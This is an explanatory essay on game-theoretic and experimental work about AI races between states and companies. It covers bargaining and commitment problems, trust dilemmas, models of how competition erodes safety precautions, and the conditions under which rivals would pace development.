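Suppose two states are disputing a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.2. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.3 and less than 0.7. In general, if the first state's chance of winning is *p* and the costs of war to the two states are *c₁* and *c₂*, both prefer a deal that gives the first state a share between *p* − *c₁* and *p* + *c₂*. Such deals exist as long as war costs something.

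The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the prize. Only one country can be the first to build superintelligence, but the countries could share control of it, or one could compensate the other with something else. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for agreements that both sides prefer to war. For example, they could draw lots, with each side's chances matching its chances in a war, but the loser would have no reason to respect the outcome.

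This version of the model assumes that arms cost nothing. If arms cost money and both states doubled their forces, the odds would still be even and both would still prefer the same splits to war, but both would be poorer. A settlement would therefore let them avoid war and spend less on arms. Private information and commitment problems can stop them from getting either benefit.

### Why don't rivals just tell each other how strong they are?

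States know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that their rivals do not. If each state in the example thought it had a 60% chance of winning, each would demand at least 0.4, and they could still agree. If each thought its chance was 75%, each would demand at least 0.55, and no split could satisfy both.

The rivals could share what they know about their own strength, but each has reasons to bluff and to keep secrets. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Fearon also describes the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and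 knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and convincing proof might have revealed the plans that made Japan's chances as good as they were.

AI capabilities would be even harder to prove. A government that showed a rival how it could break into the rival's power grid would lose its access as soon as the rival fixed the weakness. Outsiders could not easily measure these capabilities either. In 2026, analysts' estimates of how far the best Chinese models lagged differed by months, even though anyone could test those models.

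States can also back up their words with actions, but an action is convincing only if a less determined state would not have taken it. Fearon points out that such actions, like mobilising troops, often create a real risk of war. Building data centres is expensive but shows little about a state's determination, because companies would build many of them anyway.

Even if AI rivals shared information honestly, they might still fail to settle because they disagreed about their chances in a war. Fearon assumes that fully rational states with the same information would agree about who was likely to win, and he attributes disagreements caused by the complexity of war to limits on human reasoning. Those limits matter a lot here, because nobody has fought a major war with highly advanced AI on both sides. This uncertainty need not make war more likely, though. Fearon suggests in a 2025 chapter that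 if each side suspects the other has broken into its military networks, both will have less confidence in any complicated operation, which could slightly favor peace.

Powell doubts that private information can explain very long conflicts, because people who have fought each other for several years usually have a good idea of each other's strength. Rivals in a long AI race would also learn about each other, but if their systems changed substantially every few months, much of what they learned would soon be out of date.

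### Promises that a stronger rival would break

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would later have reason to break the deal. Powell shows that several apparently different versions of this problem all stem from a large, rapid shift in power.

Suppose a state has a 75% chance of winning a war this year but expects only a 25% chance next year. With the same costs as before, fighting now is worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Next year its rival will have the 75% chance and can insist on 0.55 for itself. That leaves the declining state with at most 0.45, plus whatever it enjoys in the meantime, so it does better to fight now. The rival would promise it a permanent share of 0.6 to avoid war, but both know that the rival will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

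If the state's chances fell only from 75% to 65%, the rival could insist on at most 0.15 next year. The declining state could then keep up to 0.85, so the two could reach a deal. A deal becomes impossible when the shift exceeds about 40 percentage points, which corresponds to the combined damage war would do to the two sides.

This is encouraging if the takeoff is slow and smooth, because rivals can renegotiate as power shifts by a few points a year. But even a slow takeoff can include very fast years, as Paul Christiano's example showed. A false expectation of a jump could also be harmful, because a government that expects to be helpless next year has the same reason to act now whether or not it is right.

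Uncertainty about AI makes such expectations more likely. A government that cannot measure its rival's progress has to allow for a large shift in power, even though the actual shift may be modest. It also has trouble telling whether a rival that promised to hold back is doing so, unless it can inspect the rival's work.

The problem also arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as computing chips. A country that gives up chips today may have to give up more tomorrow, because its rival will be stronger. Fearon showed in later work that this need not lead to war if each concession shifts the odds only slightly. In Powell's version of the model, where war destroys a share *d* of the prize, a concession is certain to cause fighting only if it shifts the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage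 points. A single shipment of chips is unlikely to shift the odds that much, but a long pause by the leading country might if its rival kept going.

Domestic politics can also prevent a settlement. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power chooses war over a deal that would leave the country better off, because war improves its chances of staying in power. Its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it for keeping the peace. Similarly, a company or ministry that owes its influence to the arms race might oppose a settlement that would benefit the country as a whole.

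### When peace costs more than war

States might also fight because continuing to deter each other costs too much. Powell noted that most models of war leave this cost out. The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas have made a related argument, as has the political scientist Andrew Coe, who calls the situation "costly peace".

Suppose each state has to spend 2% of the prize's value every year to deter the other. At a discount rate of 5%, a cost counts for about 5% less for each year it is delayed, so spending this amount every year forever is equivalent to spending 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 of the prize's value today. A state that takes half the prize and arms forever is left with 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. War is worth 0.3 to each state, as before, provided the winner never has to arm again. No other division of the prize would make both states prefer peace, because they would have only 0.2 to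 share after paying for their arms, and each can expect 0.3 from fighting.

If arming cost only 0.5% a year, the total would be 0.1. Peace would then be worth 0.4 to each state, and neither would want to fight. The break-even point is 1% a year.

In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of doing so indefinitely could "drive us to war" or lead to some kind of dictatorship.

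The argument works only if war ends the rivalry. If the loser recovered and both sides were arming again within about 14 years, at 2% a year, the savings would not have covered the cost of the war. Likewise, if both states expected to stop arming within 14 years without a war, each would expect to spend less than 0.2, and neither would gain by fighting to end the race sooner. Costly peace is therefore a bigger problem in a rivalry with no end in sight than in one that the rivals expect to last only as long as a takeoff of several years.

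The cost of keeping the peace includes only the AI spending that a country would not have done without a rival, so it may be lower than it seems. Lower arming costs make war less tempting, but they also make it easier to keep arming. Racing also risks accidents, which defence budgets do not include. If racing carried a 2% chance each year of a disaster that destroyed the whole prize, the prize would be worth about 29% less at the same discount rate. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to seek a settlement, but also more reason to want its rival out of the race.

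Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war far more costly. If a nuclear war cost each side five times what the prize was worth, arming would have to cost 25% of the prize every year before war became the less costly option. Both sides would also prefer any division of the prize to war, including the one they already had. But they would still struggle to reach a settlement, because neither could be sure how strong the other was or trust it to keep its word after a breakthrough, and each would want enough arms to avoid losing ground in a crisis. They would most likely keep arming without going to war.

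The prospect of nuclear war is less of a deterrent to smaller attacks. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI projects, possibly including hacking and sabotage, would cost the attacker very little. A state might try one, hoping that its rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. Mueller also notes that China might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work and then copy it, in which case it would not want to stop them.

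### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Whether the rivals could stop by agreement depends on what each would do if it were confident the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Each would therefore have a reason to cheat on an agreement to stop.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, model when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, the first country to build AGI gets a benefit *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that takes care while its rival hurries has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for risks such as loss of control, misuse and war. A country whose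 rival is taking care can expect to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by hurrying, but it also suffers *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, but if *c* is 2, each country would rather take care as long as the other does the same.

Katzke and Futerman call this more hopeful situation a trust dilemma. Both sides like mutual restraint best, but each would rather race than hold back alone. They argue that a race to superintelligence fits this description because "winning" would be so dangerous. The rival might attack before the winner had finished, the winner might lose control of its creation, or the few people in charge of it might seize power at home. They illustrate this with the following payoffs to each state:

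| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could make restraint possible even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because of the payoffs they chose. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

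It is also unclear how far Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to a *long* race. They adopt the assumption of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower everyone else, and argue that this same assumption makes racing too dangerous. In a long race between near-peers, neither side can get that kind of advantage, so winning is both less valuable and less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman expect gradual progress to let rivals keep up with one another. They think an arms control agreement covering AI in general is unlikely to succeed, though they are optimistic about an agreement not to build superintelligence.

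The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* expresses the dividing line between the two dilemmas as a probability. If a state's rival has stopped, the state can build superintelligence without competition, gaining *W* if it keeps control and losing *D* if it does not. Stopping is better when the chance of losing control is higher than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50% if it would be equally bad. How much a state would suffer if its rival won does not affect the threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win, but it does affect how sure the state needs to be that the rival has stopped. One reader of the essay objected that leaders who hoped superintelligence would greatly extend their own lives might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

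In a long race, countries face this choice repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also modelled a repeated game in which AGI might arrive in any round, and each country earns money from AI until it does. The less likely AGI is to arrive in a given round, the more these earnings matter. If countries commit to one policy at the start and hurrying is more profitable than taking care, restraint can break down even when the final prize would not justify the risk. Countries that can change policy can each threaten to hurry in later rounds if the other cheats. In a long race, that threat can sustain restraint if both earn more when both take care than when both hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

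### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and a loss of control has a payoff of −*C* for both states. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and lower if the loser shares in the benefits. Uncertainty about the technology is measured by σ. The higher it is, the less racing improves a state's odds of winning.

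For two equally capable states, neither wants to break a mutual pause if

```
C ≥ ½ · (W / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1
```

and each would pause even if its rival raced if

```
C ≥ ½ · (0.85 · W / 0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1
```

These formulas give the following thresholds for *C*:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable from | Pausing alone pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
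| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. It still prefers to pause too if losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If that ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in a trust dilemma, where both might pause or both might race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Doubling σ lowers both thresholds because racing alone then raises a state's chance of winning only to 68%.

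The threshold for a stable pause is low partly because a state that pauses in the model can still build superintelligence first, and if both pause, each has an even chance of doing so safely. In the essay's model, by contrast, stopping means giving up the prize altogether. A 15% risk of losing control would justify that only if losing control were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. Governments would probably accept a delay much more readily than a permanent ban.

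A modest lead makes a mutual pause harder to keep. Suppose one state would win 73% of the time if both followed the same policy, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Racing while the other pauses raises the leader's chance of winning by 19 percentage points and the follower's by 35, from 27% to 62%. The follower therefore keeps to a pause only if *C* is at least 2.79, while the leader does so if *C* is at least 0.39. If China is several months behind, this suggests it may need more persuading to pause than the United States does, even if both governments are equally worried about losing control.

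Nobody knows what value of *C* either government would use. Roussel and colleagues argue that its perceived value is rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper cites warnings from scientists, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But a government can fund a safety institute and still care more about beating its rival. The model also gives both states the same *C*, which may well be wrong. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts *C* at 1 and the other at 5, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would keep to a mutual pause, but it races too because its *C* is below the 8.86 at which pausing alone makes sense.

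## In theory, when does competition make AI developers less careful?

A government or company that has decided to race still has to decide how careful to be. It can test a new AI system for another three months or release it now, and it can give its safety researchers more computing power or less. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of this choice, and in all of them rivalry can lead developers to take risks that they would jointly prefer to avoid. The models differ on whether the danger is greatest when rivals are evenly matched, as near-peers would be for years in a long race.

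### How much care can a leader afford?

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 technical report; 2016 journal article). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

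A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard is content to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader therefore chooses exactly that level:

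```
safety of the winner = Δ / e     (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)
```

With *e* at 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.6 can maintain a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by only 0.1 can maintain just 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If this leader tried to keep its safety at 0.75, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.65, and winning at that level is worth much more to it than the 0.15 it gets by losing. The leader would then cut its safety to get back in front, the laggard would cut again, and so on until the leader reached 0.125. The laggard would then have to go down to 0.025 to win, and since losing is also worth 0.025 to it, it would gain nothing by cutting further.

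The laggard never builds anything in this example. The leader takes the risk because of what the laggard would otherwise do, so the danger depends heavily on how badly the laggard wants to win. If *e* is 0.4 instead of 0.8, a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety, and the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 falls to 75%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

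| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams add risk because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Ignorance reduces risk because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. AI researchers were roughly in that position in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Laboratories that compare their models on the same public tests every few months are closer to the case where capabilities are public.

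Neither pattern always holds. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67% risk, and two that know only their own run a 78% risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot (μ at 6, *e* at 0.5), going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

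### What luck and secrecy change

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar set-up to two states and let luck play a part. If *k₁* and *k₂* are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

```
exp(m·k₁) / ( exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂) )
```

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52.5% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and more than 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

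When *m* is close to zero, giving up safety hardly improves a state's chances, so neither state does it. Danger generally grows with *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it was soon spending 0.4% of national income on the project.

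This is moderately good news for a long race between near-peers. If no lead can settle the contest, *m* is low and developers gain little by cutting corners. But governments act on what they believe *m* to be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could make a race more dangerous.

Their results on secrecy are also more mixed than those of Armstrong and colleagues. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are closely matched and drop their precautions. In simulations with *e* at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6 and less dangerous below that.

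A state that cannot see its rival's capability has to base its precautions on its own capability. In the extreme case where *m* is infinite and *e* is 0.8, a state with a capability of 0.36 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.44 chooses 0.8. The weak state takes these risks even if its rival is so far ahead that they are pointless. Emery-Xu and colleagues see something similar in the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A mistaken belief can therefore speed up a race, but the case is weaker evidence about safety, since a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

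In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In an extension where the loser's can too, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and the loser is usually the less careful of the two. This assumption seems more realistic for a long AI race, since both sides would be running powerful systems for years. In another extension, a state that cares less about disasters makes its rival less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a democracy to take more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy.

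### Is a laggard safer once it has caught up?

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn about a technology as they compete. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising a level in every period. In the meantime, the state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that it knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below that limit. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

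Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Anything the laggard deploys is at the limit of its knowledge. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands much better. Stafford and colleagues plot one example in which this cuts the risk of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%. Catching up can therefore make a laggard safer, provided it would otherwise have deployed the less understood system while it was behind.

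Whether it would have gambled depends on how much it minds losing (*e*) and on *p*, the chance that deploying the cruder version ends the race. Over the range of conditions for which they proved the result, the outcome depends on *e* multiplied by *p*:

| *e* × *p* | What the states do | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Both wait until one has mastered the technology | Neither |
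| **Medium** | The laggard waits while it is behind, and both deploy once they are level | Level |
| **High** | The laggard gambles while it is behind, and both deploy more safely once they are level | One state behind |

So closer rivals are not always more dangerous. Between very hostile states, the risk is often lowest when the laggard is too weak to hope to win. It is higher when the laggard is behind but strong enough to gamble, and it can fall again once the two are level. When the laggard is strong enough to gamble, the leader may add to the danger by also deploying early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

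Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because they make a different assumption about what capability does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a more capable team is faster, and it is only as safe as competition allows. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the knowledge that makes a technology more powerful also makes any given version of it safer. Both assumptions are probably true of AI to some extent. A laboratory that understands its models better can control them better, but it can also use that understanding to build something new that it does not understand. We cannot tell from either model whether a country that is four to eight months behind counts as nearly level or as a frustrated laggard.

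Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with *e* at 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build if the risk of disaster is above about 20% per attempt. If researchers cut that risk below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then reduce it. Small safety gains are less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who would deploy the most powerful version anyway.

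These results describe the least risky equilibrium, meaning the least risky set of choices that neither state would want to change on its own. Real rivals could take greater risks. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns with three states, and when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. They warn against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull away, because reducing hostility between the rivals never increases the risk in their model and might work better.

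### When would companies slow down without a rule?

The models above are about how cautiously rivals race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models when two companies that care only about profit would choose to slow down. Each company sets its development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen, with a hazard rate of λ.

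A company's profit rises at rate α as its own AI improves and falls at rate β as its rival's improves. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, by holding development to the speed of safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and costs λ in risk. If the hazard is constant, the companies are better off pacing together when

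```
λ > (1 − g)(α − β)
```

Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06 per year, and *g* is 0.5. Profits grow by 4% a year if both companies race and by 2% if both pace. Pacing is therefore better if the hazard is above 2% a year. With a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, permanent pacing is worth about 33 times current annual profit and permanent racing 25 times. If the hazard were 1%, permanent racing would be worth 50 times current annual profit.

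It does not follow that the companies will pace whenever they would both prefer to. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Constant hazard | In the example | Which behaviour is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| **Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α** | 2% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

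When the hazard is between 2% and 5%, the companies are in a trust dilemma, so they may both race even though both would earn more by pacing. The hazard depends on the more advanced AI, so if the companies are level and only one slows down, the hazard stays the same. A company with a lead can remove the hazard by slowing down, but if its rival races regardless, the hazard returns once the rival catches up. While it goes slowly, the leader gives up improvements worth 5% of its profits a year, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5%.

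Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both thresholds, to 1% and 2.5%, because companies give up less growth when they wait for safety research. However, if the hazard grows steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development. If AI starts far beyond what safety research can handle, companies would lose so much by waiting that they may keep racing even in the region where pacing is otherwise the only equilibrium.

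### Why do hidden capabilities make pacing harder?

Each company in the pacing equilibrium needs to know whether the other is still holding back. Real companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, and let rivals see only deployed models. A company can then race in secret for the length of the delay and build a lead. Its rival starts racing too when it finds out, but never closes the gap because both are then at full speed.

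A longer delay gives a company that cheats a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting. In the example above, the formula implies that companies can keep pacing with a delay of up to about 13 months if the hazard is 2.1% a year, and nearly 12 years if it is 3%. Above 5%, they can keep pacing however long the delay is. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the companies only slightly prefer it to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

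In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, stopping is permanent. When the risk is high, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If neither can quickly find out whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about a rival usually makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions only once. They can use information to judge how many corners they need to cut, but they can't later punish or reward each other. Rivals in a long race can, as in the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues modelled, but only if they can see when the other speeds up. The argument for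 openness therefore seems stronger for a long race, although two rivals with no prospect of cooperating might still race harder if they learn how close they are, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out.

### How much too fast would laboratories go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition would speed up a takeoff. In the model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three. If they survive, a laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

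Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for the three of them together. In each case, there is a minimum cut in cumulative hazard that would make a month's delay worthwhile:

```
common rule:                      r
racing, no prize for speed:       N·r
racing for the prize:             N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π
```

The discount rate, *r*, is 0.25% a month, so under a common rule a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, or about a quarter of a percentage point of catastrophe risk when the risk is small. Without a rule, each of the three laboratories (*N* = 3) counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, which raises the threshold to 0.0075. The prize adds another 0.075, for a total of about 0.083. Here π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, which Gan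 sets at one half, and κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, which Gan sets at 0.075 a month. At that value, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize instead of one third.

These thresholds lead to very different takeoffs:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
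| **Three racing laboratories** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Prize remains, but each laboratory counts all the hazard its research adds** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra risk due to the prize, rather than to ignoring other laboratories' losses, depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the hazard they create, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two is 65%. Either cause alone would produce much less extra risk than both together, because they multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm will go three times as far for the same private gain.

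One laboratory can achieve little by slowing down alone. If it cut its research share to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the rule, the chance would fall to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves only 27% of the possible reduction. Even if that laboratory created no hazard at all, the other two, carrying on as before, would create two thirds of the original total, which is enough for a 60% chance of catastrophe. A promise by all three to slow down would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

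In the main version of Gan's model, more rivals make the race faster. Going from two laboratories to four shortens it from almost 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues have also modelled competition between AI companies. In their model, according to UChicago Harris, resources spent on speed are unavailable for safety. Gan reports that they also find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. Gan's own result is less firm if each new laboratory adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total. Each laboratory may then race less hard as the number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

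Gan also finds that publishing everything immediately would slow laboratories to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed, and each would face all the hazard its research added to the shared frontier. Real publication is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals can read it too. When Gan makes safety research more productive, laboratories race faster, which in most cases undoes between 26% and 34% of the improvement. By the same logic, safety audits that leave laboratories free to set their own speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

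### How far can these numbers be trusted?

None of these models estimates the risk of a real race. Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to show how a mechanism works. Gan's numbers look more realistic, but the most striking ones, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe, are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the rewards for speed would have to be for laboratories to race this fast, not whether they would, and how much slower the same laboratories would go under a common rule.

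A common rule still makes a takeoff safer under a much lower estimate of the danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule cuts it to 3.8%. The prize then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, instead of 65%. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and indifference to one another's losses are enough to make the laboratories race at full speed, even without a prize.

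Gan also tried a full-speed takeoff of 36 months, which is closer to a slow takeoff. If laboratories still spend half their computing power on capability research, a common rule would stretch the takeoff to 84 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Racing laboratories then finish a little over twice as fast as they would under the common rule, compared with almost four times as fast in the 18-month case. If a month's head start is instead worth the same as in the 18-month case, the laboratories spend only 33% on capability research, take 39 months, and run a 66% risk. A longer takeoff therefore weakens the pressure to race somewhat but leaves most of it in place. These figures don't show whether a slower takeoff is safer in itself, because Gan assumes a 75% risk at full speed for both lengths.

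### Do the results for companies apply to states?

Stafford and colleagues wrote about states, as did Emery-Xu and colleagues. Gan wrote about companies, as did Fudenberg and Koh. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be either. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments could plausibly be more or less cautious than companies.

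In these models, a disaster costs companies only their future earnings. Governments also have to consider their citizens' lives, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players cared about losses to society. But a company that loses a race can usually find another market, whereas a government may think losing to a hostile power would be almost as bad as a disaster. Armed forces also hide their capabilities for longer than companies with products to sell, which would give a state more time to cheat before its rival noticed.

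The biggest difference is that companies in one country have a government that can impose a common rule on all of them. Gan's model covers only one country, so it leaves out what would happen if American laboratories slowed down together and Chinese ones did not. A rule that binds every American laboratory would still restrain only one of the two countries. The results for one laboratory acting alone suggest that such a rule would reduce the danger much less than one that bound both.

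## What do experiments and recent conduct show about cutting corners?

Formal race models describe what calculating players would do, but they don't show whether real people, or the companies and governments now building AI, behave that way. Two experiments from 2026 provide some evidence on how people and AI models play a race. For companies and governments, the best evidence is what they wrote and did in 2025 and 2026.

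### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each run a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

In each round, both players choose at the same moment between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moves a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average race takes nine. Players also earn a little in every round:

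| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Play unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever is further along at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who played unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser doesn't face. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who played unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything.

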